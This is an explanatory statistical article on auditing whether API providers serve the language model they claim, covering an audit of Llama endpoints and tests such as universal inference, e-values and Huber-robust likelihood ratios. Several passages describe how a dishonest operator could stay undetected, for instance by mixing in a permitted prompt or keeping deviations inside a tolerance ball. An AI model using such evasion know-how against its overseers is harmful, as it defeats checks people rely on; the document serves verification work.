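An endpoint here is one model as served by one company. The audit covered 31 endpoints from nine companies: Amazon (Bedrock), Microsoft (Azure), Perplexity, Groq, Together AI, Replicate, Fireworks AI, Deepinfra and Anyscale. Every request specified temperature 1. The models were given 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue. The two 8-billion-parameter models were also given 20 programming problems and 20 chat questions. Testing an endpoint on one of these three sets of prompts cost less than a dollar.

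Gao and colleagues aimed to collect 250 completions per prompt from each endpoint, and each test drew 10 of these per prompt. They repeated the test ten times at the 1% significance level and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions rejected it. With three sets of prompts, they divided the significance level by three and flagged an endpoint that failed on any set.

The repetitions reuse the same pool, so they are not independent. But if each one wrongly rejects an honest endpoint with probability at most 1%, the expected share of rejections is also at most 1%, and by Markov's inequality the chance that this share reaches one half is at most 2%. When the reference weights were tested in place of an operator's endpoint, the rejection rate was at most 4% in every case except the 32-bit Llama-3.1 8B on programming problems. There it was 10%, which is well above the nominal 1% but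 far below one half.

The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's endpoints failed in every repetition. Some other results were close to the threshold. Groq's Llama-3.1 70B failed 59% of the time, while Replicate's Llama-3 70B passed with a failure rate of 48%. The count of 11 also depends on Amazon's Llama-3 70B, for which the paper reports a failure rate of 32% in one table, which would be a pass, and 58% in another. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

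A pass was weak evidence of unaltered weights. Together AI passed every test, although it had disclosed that it rounded the weights. Only one other company disclosed a change affecting outputs. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

A flagged endpoint did not necessarily give worse service. The Fireworks endpoint that failed, Llama-3.1 8B, solved 68% of the programming problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. The 16-bit reference, which the audit accepted as honest, solved 39%.

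### Perplexity's repetitive answers

Perplexity's endpoints seemed to vary their answers less than the references did. One prompt was the start of a bibliography entry for a book of interviews with horror-film veterans. All three printed samples from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B gave St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year. The three reference samples had no such details in common.

Gao and colleagues suggest caching, in which a service reuses stored answers, or a faulty temperature setting as possible explanations. Either could happen with unaltered weights. In their simulations, the Hamming test detected a temperature of 0.5 in place of 1 every time for all three models. Caching can also trigger a rejection, because it violates the test's assumption that completions are independent. The printed samples start out alike but then diverge, which fits a low temperature or a cutoff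 on unlikely tokens better than the reuse of whole answers.

A large MMD from the reference doesn't by itself show that an endpoint deviated from its claimed policy, because an honest change of temperature can also produce one. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the 32-bit reference, about the same as that between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But in the three-tool example, the honest agent at temperature 0.5 has an MMD of 0.063 from the reference at temperature 1, while the deviating agent's is only 0.048.

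Temperature may not be the whole explanation, however. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B solved 6% of the programming problems, against 67% for the 32-bit reference, and a lower temperature would not usually cause such a large drop. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to incorrect code, but both solutions they print from this endpoint for one problem are correct functions. Each follows a sentence such as "Here is the completion of the code", which the prompt had told the model to leave out, and an automatic checker might reject correct code in that form. Two samples are weak evidence, but a different system prompt or altered weights could cause the model to add such sentences.

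A verifier could narrow down the cause by running the reference at several temperatures. If the endpoint's answers matched one of these runs, altered decoding would be enough to explain them. The audit could not make this comparison because it ran both references at temperature 1.

### Settings missing from the list

The null hypothesis allowed for two precisions and otherwise assumed that the operator's settings matched the verifier's. It did not allow for added system prompts, temperature requests that the operator ignored, cutoffs, or differences in serving software. Gao and colleagues checked for added prompts indirectly by comparing input token counts, but this would miss a hidden prompt that the operator left out of the reported count.

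Default settings can also alter decoding without anyone intending it. AWS's *Meta Llama models*, the current documentation for Amazon Bedrock, lists a default temperature of 0.5 and a default top-p cutoff of 0.9. A customer who sets only the temperature would still get the cutoff, so an operator with unaltered weights could fail a test of this kind. This is not evidence of what went wrong with Amazon's endpoints in 2024, because Gao and colleagues intended to sample without a cutoff.

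A flag therefore showed that, on those prompts and dates, an endpoint's text probably followed neither reference distribution. It could not show that the operator had changed the weights or substituted another model. That was enough for the question Gao and colleagues asked, because they counted badly implemented decoding among the distortions a customer would want to know about. A customer who requests temperature 1 and gets something else has a fair complaint, but not one about model substitution.

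A test's sensitivity to temperature depends on what it measures. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit designed to ignore honest changes in sampling. The audit flagged 78% of cases with a different base model and 8% of cases in which the same model ran at a neighboring temperature, although it could still distinguish a temperature of 0. The Hamming test always caught a change from 1 to 0.5, but that change may have been larger than those in the audit, so the two results are not directly comparable.

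The verifier can instead add the missing settings to the list, and the proof still holds for any number of settings. But a deviation is detected only if it fails the test against every reference, so adding references can make deviations harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*, a version of the MMD test calibrated on 16 to 19 honest configurations had zero power against an operator who substituted another model in 10% of 200 requests. Lu and colleagues found that audits built for one fixed deployment either wrongly flag honest operators of coding agents or miss models derived from the claimed one.

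## The split likelihood ratio test: fitting the settings the verifier does not know

The audit of Llama endpoints allowed for two numerical precisions by testing against each. A temperature can take any value in a range, so a verifier can't test every value separately. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) proposed a test that covers the whole range at once. It checks whether some other policy predicts the agent's actions much better than the best-fitting honest setting does.

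For this test, the verifier has to compute the probability of each observed action under each honest setting, so it needs the reference copy's weights or a service that returns its log-probabilities. The Llama audit needed only samples. In the three-tool example, the verifier knows that the logits are 2, 1 and 0, but knows only that an honest temperature lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

### The test step by step

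1. Split the recorded actions into two halves.
2. Use the first half to estimate the policy that the agent seems to follow. Call this estimate q̂.
3. Compute the probability that q̂ gives to the actions in the second half. This is the likelihood of q̂.
4. Find the honest setting that gives those same actions the highest probability.
5. Divide the first probability by the second, and reject the operator's claim if the ratio exceeds 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

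In symbols, with x₁, x₂ and so on for the actions in the second half and p_T for the honest policy at temperature T, the ratio is

U = Π q̂(xᵢ) / max_T Π p_T(xᵢ).

Suppose the agent makes 80 choices. In the first 40 it calls A 25 times, B 4 times and C 11 times, so q̂ is (0.625, 0.100, 0.275). In the second 40 it calls A 27 times, B 4 times and C 9 times. The honest temperature that best fits the second 40 choices is 1.36, and those choices are about 60 times as probable under q̂ as under an honest agent at that temperature. The ratio is larger at every other honest temperature, and at temperature 1 it is about 120. Since 60 exceeds the threshold of 20, the verifier accuses the agent.

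The result depends on which choices fall into which half. If the verifier learns from the second 40 choices and tests on the first 40, the ratio is about 132. Wasserman and colleagues recommend averaging the two ratios by default, which they call cross-fitting. Here the average is 96. A verifier with more computing power can average over many random splits.

With a finite list of settings, this rule is equivalent to the one in the Llama audit. Dividing by the highest likelihood on the list gives the smallest of the separate likelihood ratios, so the test rejects only if every listed setting fails its own test. The maximum can also be taken over an infinite set, where testing each setting separately would be impossible.

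### Why honest operators are safe

The proof takes three short steps. Suppose the operator is honest and runs at some temperature T₀ in the range. The verifier doesn't know T₀, but the best-fitting temperature explains the second half at least as well as T₀ does. The ratio U is therefore no larger than

R = Π q̂(xᵢ) / p_{T₀}(xᵢ).

The second step is to find the mean of R. The estimate q̂ depends only on the first half of the data, so it stays fixed when we average over the second half. For one honest action, the mean of q̂(x)/p_{T₀}(x) is Σ p_{T₀}(a) × q̂(a)/p_{T₀}(a). This simplifies to the sum of q̂(a) over the three tools, which is 1. The actions are independent, so the mean of R, the product of these ratios, is also 1.

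The last step is Markov's inequality. A nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above 1. More generally,

P(U ≥ 1/α) ≤ P(R ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

This argument does not require a large sample or an accurate q̂. A bad estimate makes the test less likely to detect a deviation, but the limit on the chance of falsely accusing an honest operator still holds. The argument also works when actions depend on earlier ones, as in a long session, if the verifier multiplies together the probability of each action given everything before it. The test can therefore handle a presence penalty, provided the verifier includes the penalty's size among the settings it maximizes over.

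U is an e-value for the composite null, since its mean is at most 1 at every honest temperature. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on each other, so cross-fitting and repeated splitting are safe. P-values can't be averaged like this without a correction. According to *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2025), several groups had used such quantities under different names or none before agreeing on "e-value" in 2020.

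The method was designed for harder problems than an unknown temperature, such as deciding whether data come from one Gaussian or a mixture of two. The ordinary likelihood ratio has no tractable distribution in that problem. Ramdas and Wang know of no other way to test whether data come from a mixture of Gaussians than an e-value of this kind.

### Checking after every action

A verifier watching a live agent would rather stop as soon as the evidence is clear than wait for a fixed number of actions. The test that counted calls to C can't be used to stop early, because its false accusation rate of 3.4% applies to a single count after exactly 100 actions. Checking the count repeatedly would give an honest agent many chances to fail.

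The sequential version of universal inference replaces the split with a running prediction. Before each action, the verifier estimates the agent's policy from the earlier actions only, and records the probability that this estimate gives to the action that follows. After t actions the ratio is

M_t = Π q̂ᵢ₋₁(xᵢ) / max_T Π p_T(xᵢ), with both products running from i = 1 to t,

where q̂ᵢ₋₁ is the estimate from the first i − 1 actions. The verifier refits the honest temperature to all t actions each time. Every action now serves first as a test of the current estimate and then as material for the next one.

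The ratio M_t again stays below a simpler one, L_t, which has the true temperature T₀ in the denominator. L_t behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes all of it on each action at fair odds. On average the money neither grows nor shrinks if the operator is honest. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, extends Markov's to the whole course of such a game:

P(L_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

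To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars. Stopping early can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average final amount is at most one dollar. By Markov's inequality, the gambler then reaches 20 dollars at most 5% of the time. The verifier can therefore check the ratio after every action, stop whenever it reaches 20, or extend an inconclusive audit without raising the false accusation rate above 5%.

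### What the unknown temperature costs

Suppose first that the verifier knows which deviation to look for, so that q is the deviating policy (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) and nothing has to be learned. When the verifier also knows that an honest agent runs at temperature 1, the evidence grows by 0.155 nats per action. When the honest temperature could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the growth rate is the divergence from the nearest honest policy:

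min_T KL(q‖p_T) ≈ 0.129 nats per action.

The minimum is at a temperature of about 1.47. The average evidence reaches a likelihood ratio of 100 after about 36 actions, compared with 30 when the temperature is known. Fitting the temperature to the same actions favors the honest explanation by roughly a further third of a nat, so reaching that ratio takes two or three more actions.

Not knowing the temperature makes this deviation only slightly harder to detect, because no temperature can reproduce it. For the same reason, widening the range of allowed temperatures makes almost no difference. Even if every positive temperature counted as honest, the nearest honest policy would still be the one at temperature 1.47, and the rate would still be 0.129.

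After 100 actions, the test at the 5% level detects the deviating agent about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the verifier who protected three temperatures by counting only calls to C. A verifier using this test also doesn't have to work out in advance which comparison between tools will be informative.

### What learning the deviation costs

A verifier usually doesn't know how a dishonest operator's agent behaves, so it estimates the agent's behavior from one half of the recorded actions and tests on the other half. An estimate from m actions is slightly wrong, which reduces the evidence by about 1/(2m) nats per action tested for each free probability. An agent choosing among three tools has two free probabilities, because the third follows from the other two. With m actions in each half, the total reduction is about one nat.

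One nat is not much, but the first half of the data also contributes nothing to the ratio. An average ratio of 100 now takes about 46 actions in each half, or 92 in total. With so few unknowns, it is better to use more of the data for testing than for learning. In *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing*, Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) derive the split that gives the smallest confidence region for the mean of normally distributed data. For two unknown means at the 5% level, their formula assigns two thirds to testing and one third to learning. Splitting the agent's actions roughly this way reduces the total to about 80.

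The sequential version does even better because it tests on every action. Suppose the verifier adds one half to each tool's count before computing the estimate, so that no estimated probability is zero. Having to learn the probabilities then lowers the log of the ratio by about log n − 1 nats after n actions, and the ratio reaches 100 after about 63 actions on average.

These losses grow with the number of probabilities the verifier must estimate. An audit with 20 tasks and five tools per task has 80 free probabilities, and an even split would lose about 40 nats, which could easily exceed all the evidence in a modest sample. If the operator would probably save money by serving a particular smaller model, the verifier can run that model and use its policy as q instead of fitting q to the sample. A wrong guess reduces the power by the divergence between the agent's actual policy and the guess,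 but honest operators are still just as protected from false accusations.

### Why the verifier cannot fix the temperature in advance

The honest temperature nearest to the deviating policy is about 1.5, so the verifier might skip the fitting and use p at temperature 1.5 as the denominator for every action. This seems to give the honest operator the benefit of the doubt, and the growth rate under the deviation is still 0.129.

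It is unsafe for an honest agent at temperature 0.5. That agent calls A with probability 0.867, while an agent at 1.5 does so with probability only 0.563. Each call to A therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.665/0.563, or 1.18. Calls to B multiply it by 0.31 and calls to C by 1.65. For the honest agent at 0.5, the mean is

0.867 × 1.18 + 0.117 × 0.31 + 0.016 × 1.65 ≈ 1.09.

This is above 1, so the ratio is not an e-value. Even when the agent is honest, the log of the ratio grows by an average of 0.016 nats per action. The chance that the ratio is above 20 is about 60% after 300 actions and 83% after 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the number of actions grows. The fitted version avoids this by choosing the temperature after seeing the actions. When an agent calls A almost every time, the best-fitting temperature moves to 0.5 and the apparent evidence disappears.

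Fixing a setting in advance is safe if the fixed denominator keeps the mean at or below 1 for every honest policy. For example, if the deviation were an excessive temperature of 2 instead of a swap of B and C, the verifier could use a temperature of 1.5 as the denominator without raising the mean above 1 for any honest agent at a lower temperature. Larsson and colleagues prove this for a family of distributions that includes the policies p_T. In general, however, choosing the honest policy closest to the deviation does not guarantee that the mean stays at or below 1.

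### The best e-value against a set of policies

For a given null, the verifier wants the e-value whose logarithm grows fastest under the deviation. Larsson and colleagues prove that this e-value, which they call the numeraire, exists for any null and any specified alternative. The name comes from finance, where it refers to a portfolio against which no other has an expected gain. Similarly, if X* is the numeraire and X is any other e-value, the mean of X/X* under the deviation is at most 1.

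The numeraire is a likelihood ratio, q/p*, whose denominator p* is the reverse information projection of q onto the null. For an ordinary set of policies, this is the closest point to q, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among the honest policies and all their mixtures. The nearest single temperature failed because the null includes these mixtures.

For one action of the three-tool agent, p* mixes the policies at the two extreme temperatures, with weight 0.195 on 0.5 and 0.805 on 1.5. It gives the tools probabilities of 0.622, 0.255 and 0.122. Larsson and colleagues prove that the mean of q/p* must be at most 1 under every honest policy. Here the mean is exactly 1 at temperatures 0.5 and 1.5 and lower everywhere between them, so p* meets this condition.

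The table compares four denominators. The first three numeric columns show how much one call to each tool multiplies the evidence. The fourth shows the highest mean at any honest temperature, which must not exceed 1, and the last shows the average gain in nats when the agent deviates.

| Denominator | A | B | C | Highest honest mean | Nats per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 2.72 | 1.07 | 0.155 |
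| Temperature 1.5 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 1.65 | 1.09 | 0.129 |
| Best temperature for each action | 0.77 | 0.31 | 1.65 | 0.77 | −0.159 |
| Projection p* | 1.07 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.120 |

Multiplying the numeraires of successive actions gives a test that stays valid even if the honest temperature changes between actions, as it might if an operator ran several servers with different settings. At a rate of 0.120 nats per action, the ratio takes about 38 actions to reach 100. No test based on e-values that allows for such changes can have a higher rate, because an honest operator who picked between the two extreme temperatures at random, with the weights above, would produce exactly p*.

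With the same null, universal inference must let every action have its own best-fitting temperature, as in the third row. The evidence then shrinks by 0.159 nats per action even though the agent is deviating, so the test would never catch this agent. Larsson and colleagues show that the numeraire is always at least as large as the universal inference e-value for the same null and alternative, and usually larger, so the numeraire is preferable when it is available.

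With a single constant temperature, however, little is left to gain. No e-value for that null can grow faster than 0.129 nats per action, and universal inference falls short of this only by the third of a nat it loses to fitting. Universal inference is also much easier to apply, because it needs one maximization, whereas the numeraire needs a projection onto all mixtures of honest policies. If the setting stays constant, that projection must be done over sequences of actions.

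The assumption that a setting is constant can matter more than its range. If every positive temperature counts as honest and the temperature may change between actions, the rate drops to 0.037 nats per action, and reaching a ratio of 100 takes about 124 actions. The test can then rely only on the fact that an honest agent never prefers C to B.

### Unknown system prompts

Unlike temperature, system prompts have no formula that gives the policy under each one, so the simplest way to include them is a finite list. The verifier runs the reference copy with each prompt, computes the likelihood of the observed actions at each temperature, and uses the highest value as the denominator of the ratio. The list can also include cutoffs such as top-p. The agent's first call to C rules out any cutoff that forbids C, because the likelihood under that cutoff is then zero.

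An honest operator's actual prompt may be missing from the list, as with the harmless wordings of the Fisher question. Wasserman and colleagues offer a second method, which replaces the highest likelihood in the denominator with any upper bound on it. This works because the proof only needs the denominator to be at least as large as the honest likelihood.

If the verifier could establish that no acceptable prompt raises the probability of any tool by more than 10%, multiplying the denominator by 1.1 for each action would protect every operator with an acceptable prompt. It would also subtract log 1.1, or 0.095 nats, from the evidence per action, leaving only 0.034 of the original 0.129 nats. Reaching a ratio of 100 would then take about 137 actions instead of 36. If prompts could raise probabilities by 14%, no evidence would remain. An allowance of 14% is small, given that rewording the system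 prompt drastically changed some of GPT-3.5's tool shares in the experiments by Blankenstein and colleagues.

A reasoning mode also needs an upper bound, because the verifier can't compute the average over all possible reasoning exactly and can only estimate it by sampling. If the estimate is too low, the denominator is too small and the proof no longer applies.

Allowing any prompt at all defeats the test. Suppose an honest operator may use the extra prompt "always use tool C" for some actions and not for others, as an operator might for a good reason. An operator who uses it for 23% of actions, chosen at random, and otherwise runs the ordinary agent at temperature 0.5 calls A with probability 0.767 × 0.867 = 0.665 and B with probability 0.767 × 0.117 = 0.090, leaving 0.245 for C. These are exactly the deviating policy's probabilities. Larsson and colleagues prove that no e-value has a positive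 expected logarithm against a policy that is a mixture of honest ones, so in this case no amount of data would produce evidence.

Requiring the prompt to stay the same throughout the audit restores the test. A single call to A or B rules out "always use tool C", and the rate returns to 0.129. But a constant prompt could be "if A is unsuitable, prefer C to B", and a model that followed it might behave almost like the deviating policy. If the verifier accepts every prompt as honest, the test can detect only behavior that no prompt could produce in the claimed model. A strong model can be prompted to answer like a weak one, so the operator could attribute the behavior of many cheap substitutes to a prompt. The verifier therefore has to restrict the acceptable prompts, for instance by requiring the operator to disclose the prompt or choose it from an approved set.

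### How cautious the test is

The 5% level is an upper limit, and the actual false accusation rate is often far lower. With 100 actions and a known deviating policy, the test wrongly accuses an honest three-tool agent less than 0.2% of the time at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The limit comes from Markov's inequality, which is exact only for a quantity that is always either 0 or 1/α, and likelihood ratios rarely take only those two values.

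Takatsu (2025), in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference*, calculated that in well-behaved models that contain the true distribution, a universal confidence set with nominal 95% coverage contains the true parameter at least 99.3% of the time in large samples. The corresponding test of a single honest policy would falsely reject it at most 0.7% of the time, instead of 5%. As the number of unknowns grows relative to the data, the coverage can approach 100%. An honest operator is then almost never accused, but the test also misses many deviations.

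Dunn and colleagues measured the loss for normally distributed data, where an exact classical test exists. They compared the squared radii of the two tests' confidence regions, which are inversely proportional to the amount of data. For two unknown means at the 5% level, their formula gives the universal region a squared radius 3.3 times the classical one on average, so the universal test would need about 3.3 times as much data to produce a region of the same size. With many unknown means the factor approaches 4, but averaging over many random splits reduced it to about 1.5.

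*Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) recovers some of the power by randomizing the threshold. The verifier draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and rejects if the ratio reaches V/α instead of 1/α. The false accusation rate is still at most α. A ratio of 15, which would fall short of the fixed threshold of 20, now leads to an accusation with probability 75%. The randomness may be hard to defend to an operator, since a second verifier with the same evidence could draw a different number and reach the opposite verdict. Takatsu's correction instead brings the coverage to the nominal level in large samples, but gives up the guarantee for small ones.

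Some excess caution may be welcome when an accusation would have serious consequences, but less so in routine screening, where each extra action costs money and the verifier can follow up on a suspicious result.

### Honest settings outside the range

This caution does not protect an honest operator whose setting the verifier left out. Suppose the operator runs the three-tool agent at temperature 0, so the agent always calls the most likely tool, A. The verifier allows only temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. From the first half of the actions, the verifier learns that A is almost certain, but the best-fitting setting in that range gives A a probability of only 0.867. With 28 actions in each half, and 0.5 added to each tool's count, the ratio is 20.8. Because the agent always calls A, the test at the 5% level is certain to accuse the operator after 56 actions.

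How quickly the verifier falsely accuses an honest agent depends on how far the agent's true setting lies from the range and on which alternative the verifier uses. Once the verifier has learned the policy of an honest agent at temperature 2, each action adds only about 0.008 nats of false evidence, so an accusation would typically take around a thousand actions. If the verifier tests only for the swap of B and C, it will not accuse the honest agent at temperature 0, because the swapped policy predicts that agent's calls to A worse than the honest policy at temperature 0.5 does. Learning the alternative lets the test detect unanticipated deviations, but it also makes the test sensitive to any honest setting outside the range.

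Takatsu's analysis confirms that no general rule predicts the direction of the error. When the true distribution lies outside the model, universal inference may be invalid, exact or extremely conservative, depending on the true distribution and on the estimate learned from the first half. For temperature, the verifier can solve the problem by widening the range, which barely weakens the test against the swapped policy as long as the temperature is constant. The verifier can't widen a list of prompts in the same way, so guarding against a missing prompt requires a test that tolerates some distance from every listed policy.

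## Robust tests: allowing for departures that nobody listed

Robust tests are designed not to flag any policy within a chosen distance of the listed ones, whatever caused the difference. This protects an honest operator whose system prompt wasn't listed, but also a dishonest one, as long as their policies stay within that distance. The verifier's choice of distance therefore matters a lot.

### Clipping the likelihood ratio

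Suppose the three-tool agent also has a tool D, which deletes files. The honest agent calls D once in 10,000 actions and the deviating agent calls it in 5% of actions, while both choose among the other tools in the same proportions. Each call to D multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of deviation by 500. An accusation at the 5% level requires a ratio of only 20, so if an unlisted system prompt leads an honest agent to call D once, that call may be enough for an accusation.

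Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, allowed for unlisted departures by surrounding each hypothesis with a set of nearby distributions, often called a ball. One such ball contains every policy that follows the honest policy p with probability 1 − ε and does anything otherwise. His test then limits how much any single observation can contribute by replacing likelihood ratios above an upper limit c″ with c″ and those below a lower limit c′ with c′.

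For tool D and ε = 0.02, the limits are 0.97 and 2.44. A call to D now multiplies the evidence by 2.44 instead of 500, so reaching a ratio of 20 takes at least four calls. This protection slows detection because the average evidence from the deviating agent falls from 0.262 to 0.016 nats per action, and a ratio of 100 now takes about 286 actions instead of 18. The test allows an honest agent to call D in about 2% of actions, so only the gap between 2% and 5% counts as evidence.

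The limits follow from the balls. With p as the honest policy and q as the deviating one, the upper limit solves

(1 − ε) × [ p(ratio < c″) + q(ratio ≥ c″) / c″ ] = 1,

and a mirror-image equation gives c′. For the original three tools at temperature 1, with ε = 0.02, the equation reads 0.98 × (0.910 + 0.245/c″) = 1, so c″ is 2.22. The lower limit is 0.45. Calls to A, B and C then multiply the evidence by 1, 0.45 and 2.22, where the unclipped ratios were 1, 0.37 and 2.72.

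These clipped values are a likelihood ratio between two policies, an honest-looking one (0.652, 0.240, 0.108) and a deviating one (0.652, 0.108, 0.240). Each lies in its own ball, and the two are as hard to tell apart as the balls allow, so statisticians call them a least favorable pair. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that such a pair reduces the robust problem to an ordinary test between two known distributions. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) adds that the pair's likelihood ratio is the e-value with the best worst-case growth.

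### From a clipped ratio to an e-value

Huber showed that his test has the best possible trade-off between false accusations and missed deviations, but he did not show how to set its threshold for a given false accusation rate. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) gives a short calculation for setting it. The calculation also covers a larger ball, which contains every policy within total variation distance ε of p.

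Take any policy r in that ball. Turning p into r means moving at most ε of probability from some actions to others. If the ratio always lies between c₁ and c₂, the most damaging move takes probability ε from an action worth c₁ and gives it to one worth c₂. The mean of the ratio therefore obeys

mean under r ≤ mean under p + ε(c₂ − c₁).

Dividing the ratio by the right-hand side gives a quantity whose mean is at most 1 for every policy in the ball, so it is an e-value. The verifier can multiply these e-values over successive actions and monitor the product, as in the previous section's sequential test.

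For the three tools at temperature 1, the clipped ratio has a mean of 0.975 under p. Adding 0.02 × (2.22 − 0.45) gives a divisor of 1.010. After division, the deviating agent supplies 0.113 nats per action instead of 0.155, and reaching a ratio of 100 takes about 41 actions instead of 30.

The formula also shows why clipping is necessary for tool D. Without it, the ratio ranges up to 500 and the divisor is about 11. Dividing by 11 would subtract 2.4 nats per action, far more than the 0.262 that the deviating agent's actions add, so the test would never catch the agent.

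Saha and Ramdas let the honest agent's policy move anywhere within the ball before each action, in response to what has already happened. This covers, for example, an agent that behaves slightly oddly after an error message. But the policy has to stay within the ball at every action, not just on average. The presence penalty of 1.5 from the earlier example moves the policy by 0.36 in total variation after a call to A, so no small ball covers it. A verifier who considers such penalties honest has to include them explicitly in the null.

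The paper's experiments use synthetic numbers, not data from agents. In one, 99% of the data came from the null, a normal distribution, and 1% from a very wide Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers. The robust tests accumulated no evidence against the null, while the evidence from the ordinary tests fluctuated wildly. When the data came from the alternative, the robust tests' evidence grew faster with smaller ε, approaching the ordinary test's rate.

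Ignoring a small error in the reference is defensible only in very short audits. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that an e-value test built on an approximate null has a false accusation rate of at most α plus the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the whole record. If the actions are independent and the two distributions differ by 0.02 for each action, that distance is at most 0.02 times the number of actions. At the 5% level, the bound on the false accusation rate is then 25% after ten actions and exceeds 100% after 48.

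### A small ball around many policies

Saha and Ramdas also handle composite nulls. They start from the numeraire, the fastest-growing e-value against a set of policies, and clip it. They then divide the clipped e-value by the sum of its highest mean under any listed policy and the same allowance ε(c₂ − c₁). When no formula gives the highest mean, they suggest approximating it on a grid of settings.

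For the three-tool agent with a varying honest temperature, the numeraire's multipliers were 1.07, 0.35 and 2.00, and its highest honest mean was 1. With ε = 0.02 and no clipping, the divisor is

1 + 0.02 × (2.00 − 0.35) ≈ 1.033.

Its logarithm is about 0.032, so the evidence falls from 0.120 to 0.088 nats per action, and reaching a ratio of 100 takes about 53 actions instead of 38. Against this deviating agent, no e-value for the enlarged null could grow faster than about 0.089 nats per action, so the simple division loses almost no evidence.

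Clipping makes the test worse in this case. The full recipe of Saha and Ramdas gives 0.071 nats per action and about 65 actions, because clipping reduces the evidence from calls to C by more than it reduces the divisor. Clipping helps when some rare action provides very strong evidence, but with three tools the ratios are already moderate.

The verifier could instead drop the range of temperatures and draw one larger ball around temperature 1. It would need an ε of about 0.10 to cover an honest agent at 1.5, and the deviating agent is only 0.155 away. Even the best possible e-value would then grow by about 0.018 nats per action and take around 260 actions to reach 100. A ball large enough to cover temperature 0.5 as well would also include the deviating agent.

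A change of temperature moves the policy along a single curve, so a ball large enough to cover that change also allows equally large departures in every other direction. Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in practice when they tested tolerance around a single deployment of a coding agent. The verifier should therefore describe explicitly each setting that has a formula or a short list of values, and use the ball only for the rest.

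The distance between the hypotheses limits how large the ball can be. Saha and Ramdas also put a ball around the deviating policy, to allow for a dishonest agent that doesn't behave exactly as expected. The two balls overlap once ε reaches half the distance between their centers. In the example, the nearest mixture of honest temperatures is 0.141 from the deviating policy, so ε has to stay below about 0.07.

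All this assumes that the verifier can specify the deviation. According to *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026), the classical theory supplies the clipped ratio for two separated balls. A verifier often has only one. Saha and Ramdas partly solve this by estimating the deviating policy from earlier actions with a method that outliers can't distort much, such as a median. As in universal inference, a bad estimate reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid.

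### Asking which description is closer

Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, allow every policy on the list to be wrong, even far from the honest policy, and ask which one is closest to the agent's actual policy. Their test compares two candidates, P₀ and P₁. The null hypothesis is that the actual policy is at least as close to P₀ as to P₁.

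Ordinary universal inference can fail at this task. Suppose an agent picks the first of two tools very slightly more than half the time, and the list contains only two policies, one that picks the first tool 25% of the time and one that picks it 75% of the time. The 75% policy is closer to the agent's behavior, so a 95% confidence set should include it at least 95% of the time. But about half the time, the first half of the data fits the 25% policy better, and in about half of those cases the second half also fits it much better. The set therefore leaves out the 75% policy about a quarter of the time.

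The failure comes from the threshold. When the truth lies between two candidates, the log-likelihood ratio wanders like a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of actions n. A fixed threshold such as log 20 can't contain it. One version of the robust test therefore requires the average log-likelihood ratio to exceed

w × √( log(1/α) / (2n) ),

where w is the gap between the largest and smallest log ratios that one action can produce. For the deviating agent against the honest policy at temperature 1, w is 2 nats. The average evidence of 0.155 nats passes this threshold after about 250 actions, whereas it passes the ordinary threshold of log 20 after about 20.

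Park and colleagues also extend the test to two sets of policies. An auditor could put the honest settings in one set and the suspected substitutes in the other, and accuse only if the agent's policy is closer to some substitute than to any honest setting. This helps the honest operator at temperature 0, whom the split test in the previous section falsely accused. That agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.14 nats from the honest policy at temperature 0.5 and 0.41 nats from the policy that swaps B and C, so the new null hypothesis covers it.

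But the closest description is a poor basis for an accusation. An operator who sends 40% of requests to the deviating agent and serves the rest honestly at temperature 1 has a policy closer to the honest one, so the test would clear this operator however many actions the verifier collected. Conversely, an honest operator whose prompt tells the agent to prefer C could have a policy closer to the deviating one. The verifier also has to name the substitutes, because if the second set contained every possible policy, one member would match the agent exactly, and any unlisted honest setting would again lead to an accusation. The method is better suited to later in an audit, when the verifier already knows that something is different and wants to find which of several named models fits best.

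The result also depends on the choice of distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite when a policy's cutoff forbids even one rare action that the agent takes, so the closest policy on the list may be one that behaves nothing like the agent. Total variation avoids this problem, but Park and colleagues' general test for it protects an operator only if the substitute is at least three times as far from the agent's behavior as the honest policy is. The operator at temperature 0 doesn't meet that condition, because its behavior is 0.13 from the honest policy and 0.33 from the substitute.

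### What tolerance costs when the deviation is unknown

A verifier who can't name a deviation may want to accept any policy within ε₁ of the reference and reject any policy farther away than ε₂. Computer scientists call this tolerant testing. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many samples it takes when there are k possible outputs. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the answer is

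√k / ε₂² + (k / log k) × max( ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)² ).

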